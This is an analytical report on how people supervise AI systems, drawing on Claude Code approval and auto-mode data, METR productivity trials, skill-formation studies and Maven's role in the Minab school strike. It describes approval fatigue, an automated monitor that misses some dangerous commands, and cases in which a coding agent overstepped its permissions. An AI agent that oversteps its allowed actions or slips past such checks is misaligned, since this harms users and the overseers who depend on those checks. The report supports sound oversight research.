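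The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but it indicates how much there is to review. An engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would now add 4,500. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take seven and a half hours, so she has to decide what to read closely and what to leave to tests or another AI system.

In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. One request typically set off about ten actions. Requests from users who seemed to know the subject well set off 12, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into errors, these experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Expertise meant knowing the subject of the task, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script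 must enforce counted as an expert. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went well, and nobody checked whether the code worked a month later.

In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported less deep concentration and less control over design when they worked with AI. They also reported switching between tasks more frequently and losing track more often of what their code should do. *Programming by Chat* (2026), which examined 11,579 real sessions, found that people often reported a fault with a phrase like "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. They also asked it how the code worked and whether it was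 correct. If the assistant has misunderstood the task, its answers to both questions may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Approvals and interruptions

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Interruptions rose too. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

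The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt. Experienced users may have learned when the agent needs watching, in which case their trust is better calibrated. Or they may have stopped checking, and interrupt mainly when the agent is slow or they have changed their minds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste.

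The sample makes it harder to choose between these interpretations. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who lost confidence in the product had presumably left by then, so the rise partly reflects which users remained.

More data of the same kind would not settle the question. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 turns, and two users each interrupt 90 turns.

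| | Bad turns interrupted (of 50) | Good turns interrupted (of 950) | Interruption rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Well-calibrated user | 40 | 50 | 9% |
| Complacent user | 5 | 85 | 9% |

As with uptake and resistance, Anthropic would have to separate good turns from bad ones, including those nobody stopped. Following the same people over time would also help, as would seeing whether they check more when the agent works on something it handles badly or has just made a serious mistake.

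### Permission prompts that people stop reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the prompts asking them to approve a command, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier article. The high rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But people who see hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

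The company tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding project without knowing what the study was about. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check called auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

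Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, about 5 per cent. Using both the automatic check and human review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default, so these results suited it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer whose database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Still, the decline is what one would expect from Mackworth's vigilance experiments. Real users could also do much better than the testers' catch rate of one in seven and still miss most of the danger.

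Many users were already avoiding the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, often broad enough to allow almost anything. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. This is sensible, but users who rarely see prompts will start to see them when the agent is already in difficulty, much like the circumstances in which Bainbridge's operators took over.

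In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, auto mode missed 17 per cent. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Choosing what to check

Users can put their attention in different places, and each choice costs something.

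| What the user checks | What this can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | A harmful command before it runs | Constant interruptions and fading attention; single commands say little about whether the program is right |
| The plan | A misunderstood request, before the agent writes any code | Mistakes in the details stay hidden, and the agent may depart from the plan |
| The finished result | What the agent actually built | A lot of reading, and harm from earlier commands has already happened |

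People seem to read plans. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of them, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans are short and infrequent, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Some users will reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

Manual approval is probably most useful before actions that nobody can undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so the ferry company's programmer can reverse a bad edit in seconds, but she can't take back an e-mail telling 10,000 passengers that their bookings are cancelled. If the agent asks only before such actions, she will see few prompts and have a reason to read each one.

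A programmer can review an agent's work more easily if she has decided beforehand what would count as correct. For example, she could write a test that tries to claim a refund on the day of departure. If the agent writes all the tests, they may pass because they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

### How fast developers think they are

Supervisors also need to know whether the arrangement is working, and programmers have judged this poorly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most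 developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, did not find the earlier slowdown. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

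METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing the city on foot after getting used to Uber. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably discouraged participation further. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long any one task had taken them.

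Developers may know more about where AI helps than the first trial suggested. For the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. They could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

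Since then, the evidence has come mostly from self-reports. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had expected the estimate for speed to be higher than those for value. Speed and value can differ because people take on different work when they use AI. If an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken a programmer ten, she is ten times as fast, but she might not have made the chart without the agent. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

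Coding agents have improved so much that they probably now make programmers much faster. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. But nobody has repeated the comparison between programmers' perceived and measured speed with such agents, so it is unknown whether programmers have become better at judging their own work.

### Learning with an assistant

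A programmer can work faster and still learn less, just as surgical trainees learned less when the robot took over the work they used to learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

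The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. They did the work at Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

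Averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
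| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took no longer. The last row is the most interesting for supervisors of agents, because the two people in it let the assistant write the code and still understood it. But two is a very small sample, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. An experiment that assigned people to these patterns would be more convincing.

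GPT-4o is long obsolete, and a chat assistant leaves the user more to do than an agent does. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to be worse for learning. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. In their study, 54 computing students built a web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and with fewer faults, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent's users started from better code but knew it less well, and they lost most of their lead.

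How the students reviewed the agent's edits also affected their understanding, or at least correlated with it. Those who let edits through by typing the next request averaged about 62 per cent on the questions, those who accepted all changes at once 66 per cent, and those who accepted them file by file 78 per cent. The file-by-file group was small and had known more to begin with, yet it still scored below the chatbot users' average. Unlike METR's developers, the students who used the agent recognised its drawback. They said they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent.

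Programmers lose some understanding of their code when a model writes it, even when the program is very short. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted errors in code that 35 people had just produced, partly by hand and partly with a model. On average, the participants found 11 per cent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and were 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

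How much this matters depends on what the programmer will have to do later. Anthropic's usage data suggest that knowing the subject is nearly enough to get a task done with an agent. They don't show whether the same person could repair the program when the agent is stuck, or notice subtle errors in it. Because the quickest way of working teaches the least, a company that wants some of its staff to have these skills will probably have to give them time to write code by hand or to question the agent about the code it wrote.

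### New models without a new type rating

A coding agent changes far more often than the aircraft a pilot is certified to fly. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's publications about Claude Code referred to four versions of its Opus model (4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 5), and no regulator asked for a list of the differences between them.

Users may not revise their habits with each new model. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that they grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. If people had reassessed the agent at each release, one would expect some jumps. Such long turns are very unusual, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that trust carries over from one model to the next. That does little harm if the new model is better at everything, but in Bansal's game, players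 lost money when an update moved the errors to cases where they had learned to trust the system.

Unlike pilots, programmers can undo most mistakes, run tests in minutes and often go back to the older model. A team could also try each new version on a few dozen past tasks, like the navy with its old cases, and give colleagues a short list of what had changed. The list would be incomplete, but most users now get none. Colleagues could then approve more of the new version's work by hand until they had seen how it performed.

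The supervision software also changes. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had never chosen a setting got a notice in the product, and a model began approving actions that they used to approve themselves. An airline would have to retrain its crews before changing who checks the autopilot.

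## Military staffs using the Maven targeting system

Since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, US military officers have been approving targets in a large war using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Their job is much like that of people who use coding agents, in that software proposes more than they could produce themselves and they decide what goes ahead. However, they can't undo a missile strike the way a programmer can restore a deleted file.

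### From sensor data to an approved target

Maven began in 2017 as a Defense Department project for analyzing drone video. Cameras recorded more than analysts could watch, so the project used machine learning to pick out objects of interest, according to an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), based on Washington Post reporting, describes Maven as now a planning tool that combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data for commanders. While commanders planned the Iran campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helps evaluate strikes afterwards.

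Only parts of Maven are learned systems, including its image recognition and a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven's databases and maps are presumably ordinary programmed software. An out-of-date database entry is a different fault from a misread image, and retraining the neural network would not correct it.

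According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven's image recognition identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do much better, but an operator would still need to know how much less to trust an identification made through cloud.

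Between a proposal and a strike there are several human decisions:

1. **Keeping the record.** The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current.
2. **Checking old information.** If the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers should verify them against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.
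3. **Preparing the target.** Officers at the regional headquarters, which for Iran is US Central Command, check what they have received and set the coordinates.
4. **Legal review.** Military lawyers examine the proposed strike.
5. **Approval.** A three-star commander usually decides, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

This puts Maven no higher than level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nothing happens until a person approves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The value of his assurance about human decisions depends on which of the five steps became faster.

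### Minutes of attention per target

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison of output gives little indication of how many mistakes the smaller team would catch.

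According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day.

The table shows what 1,000 targets in a day would mean for the people reviewing them. The staff sizes and hours are assumptions, and the first staff size, 20 people, comes from the exercises.

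| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Working time | Time per target |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 people, 12 hours each | 240 hours | 14 minutes |
| 200 people, 12 hours each | 2,400 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| One commander who approves them all in 12 hours | 12 hours | 43 seconds |
| One commander who spends an hour a day on them for four weeks beforehand | 28 hours | 1 minute 41 seconds |

The 14 minutes have to cover all the work on a target, so if two analysts and a lawyer each look at it separately, they get under five minutes apiece. A larger staff can examine each target for longer, but the approving commander gets no more time. In 43 seconds, or even in 101, he can read a summary and ask about anything odd in it, but he has to trust the staff and the software for the rest.

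The calculation is too harsh in one respect, because much of the work was done before the war. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If that meant 5,000 hours, it would allow five hours for each of the first 1,000 targets, or 23 minutes for each of the 13,000 struck in the first month. But some American targets came from plans that were years old, and three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that these might not have been rechecked. Only recent work on a target should count, because a building that an analyst studied in 2012 may have changed hands since.

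Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He expects mistakes as a result.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said it had grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

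The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had public entrances and a painted sports field. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces hit the school by mistake with a Tomahawk missile while attacking the base. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which still labelled the building a military target.

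Why nobody corrected the error is less certain. Press reports offer three explanations, and nearly all of them come from anonymous officials.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, since the satellite images show how much the site had changed. Some analysts had noticed, but Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that their observations never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note was missed and that systems did not exchange information. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the military had kept revalidating the target although an analyst had reportedly raised concerns as early as 2019.

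Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

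**Over-reliance on AI** is the most disputed explanation. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who described a series of preventable failures that included relying too much on Palantir's technology. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as another factor. EconoTimes adds that Maven had recommended the site, according to Bloomberg. These articles and Chennamkulath's all draw on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

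In March, by contrast, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

The March and September accounts could both be right. If Maven recommended the building because the database called it a naval facility, an officer who took the recommendation as confirmation would have counted one old record twice. Radiologists in Agarwal's study did much the same when they gave separate weight to an AI prediction based on the same X-ray they were reading. The original error would be human, and reliance on the software would have helped it go uncorrected. But no published evidence shows that an officer reasoned this way at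 Minab.

People can make such a mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people. AI could make this kind of error more likely by giving people more targets to check in the same time, but it is not known whether it did so at Minab.

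If CNN's sources are right, the commanders disregarded a correct warning from a machine, so their problem was partly the reverse of automation bias. Designers would then need to find out how often the warning appeared. If most of the older records carried one, commanders may have come to treat it as routine, just as users of Claude Code stopped reading its permission prompts.

### What the Pentagon and the companies have said

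In April, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation into the strike, according to members of Congress. In early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

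Cohen reported later that month that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews. Nobody had ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Officers still approving strikes on Iran therefore could not learn from what their colleagues had told the investigators.

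Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true even if Maven did recommend the school, because software can work as designed and still pass on a bad record. Human-systems integration is more broadly concerned with whether the software, data and staff together could catch such an error.

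Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The administration objected to these limits, called the company a "supply chain risk", and by March was replacing Claude with rival models. Whatever Maven's users had learned about Claude's errors might not apply to the models replacing it. Anthropic sued the administration in March. According to the Post, Anthropic's lawyers cited media reports that the military had used the company's tools in the attack on Iran.

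### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The current version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

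Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status on it, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also periodically review the training that teaches operators what the system can and cannot do. These requirements are sensible, and most of them would have helped Patriot's crews in 2003.

The directive applies to weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets for people to approve. On a plain reading, it covers a missile that chooses its own target but not software that helps a staff choose a target for an ordinary missile. A staff could therefore comply fully with the directive while approving 1,000 targets a day based on old records.

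The 2023 version was in force when the war began. It is department policy, not law, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The department's leaders have called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement before the department depends on systems designed without one.

### Decision times, procurement and training

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). ARI's main proposal is to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt.

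The exemption exists because delay can also kill people. A ballistic missile approaching at 1,500 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in five seconds, and a battery that waits may lose its only chance to intercept it. But the exemption would also cover some of the situations where rushing a decision is most dangerous. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. But in 2003 Patriot misclassified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

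A five-second minimum review time would change nothing for a staff using Maven. Even the commander with 43 seconds per target has far more time than that, but still too little to compare a recent satellite image with the record. A longer minimum that depended on the kind of target would make more sense. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away during a review. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the faster campaign had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which presumably saved lives. There is usually time to recheck a building that has stood in one place for ten years, although the attacker may lose the advantage of surprise.

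The software could also hold back any fixed target until someone has examined a recent image of it. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour shift. That looks feasible, since the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands. Ten minutes might not always be enough, but an analyst who sees a sports field beside a supposed naval building should at least question the target. Commanders would want to be able to override the block, and if CNN's account is correct, some would do so.

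ARI's second proposal would require suppliers to show, before the government awards a contract, that their systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A model card would list the tests, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. The card would help with image recognition, because a staff that knows the software performs poorly in cloudy conditions can check identifications made in those conditions first. It would not show that a single database entry was out of date.

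Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Palantir, the supplier, may be starting to change this, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection.

Training could use the same kind of exercise that showed how fast a small staff can work. Organisers might hide 20 outdated records among 1,000 proposed targets, run the exercise at wartime speed, and count how many of the 20 the staff reject. They should also count the sound targets the staff reject by mistake. Repeating the exercise with 20, 50 and 200 people would show how many reviewers a given pace requires, which the manpower planners need to know before they cut the staff.

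Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. There is little evidence so far that AI has made targeting safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm there increased after the technology was introduced, but the number and type of strikes may also have changed, so the increase alone does not show that AI was responsible.
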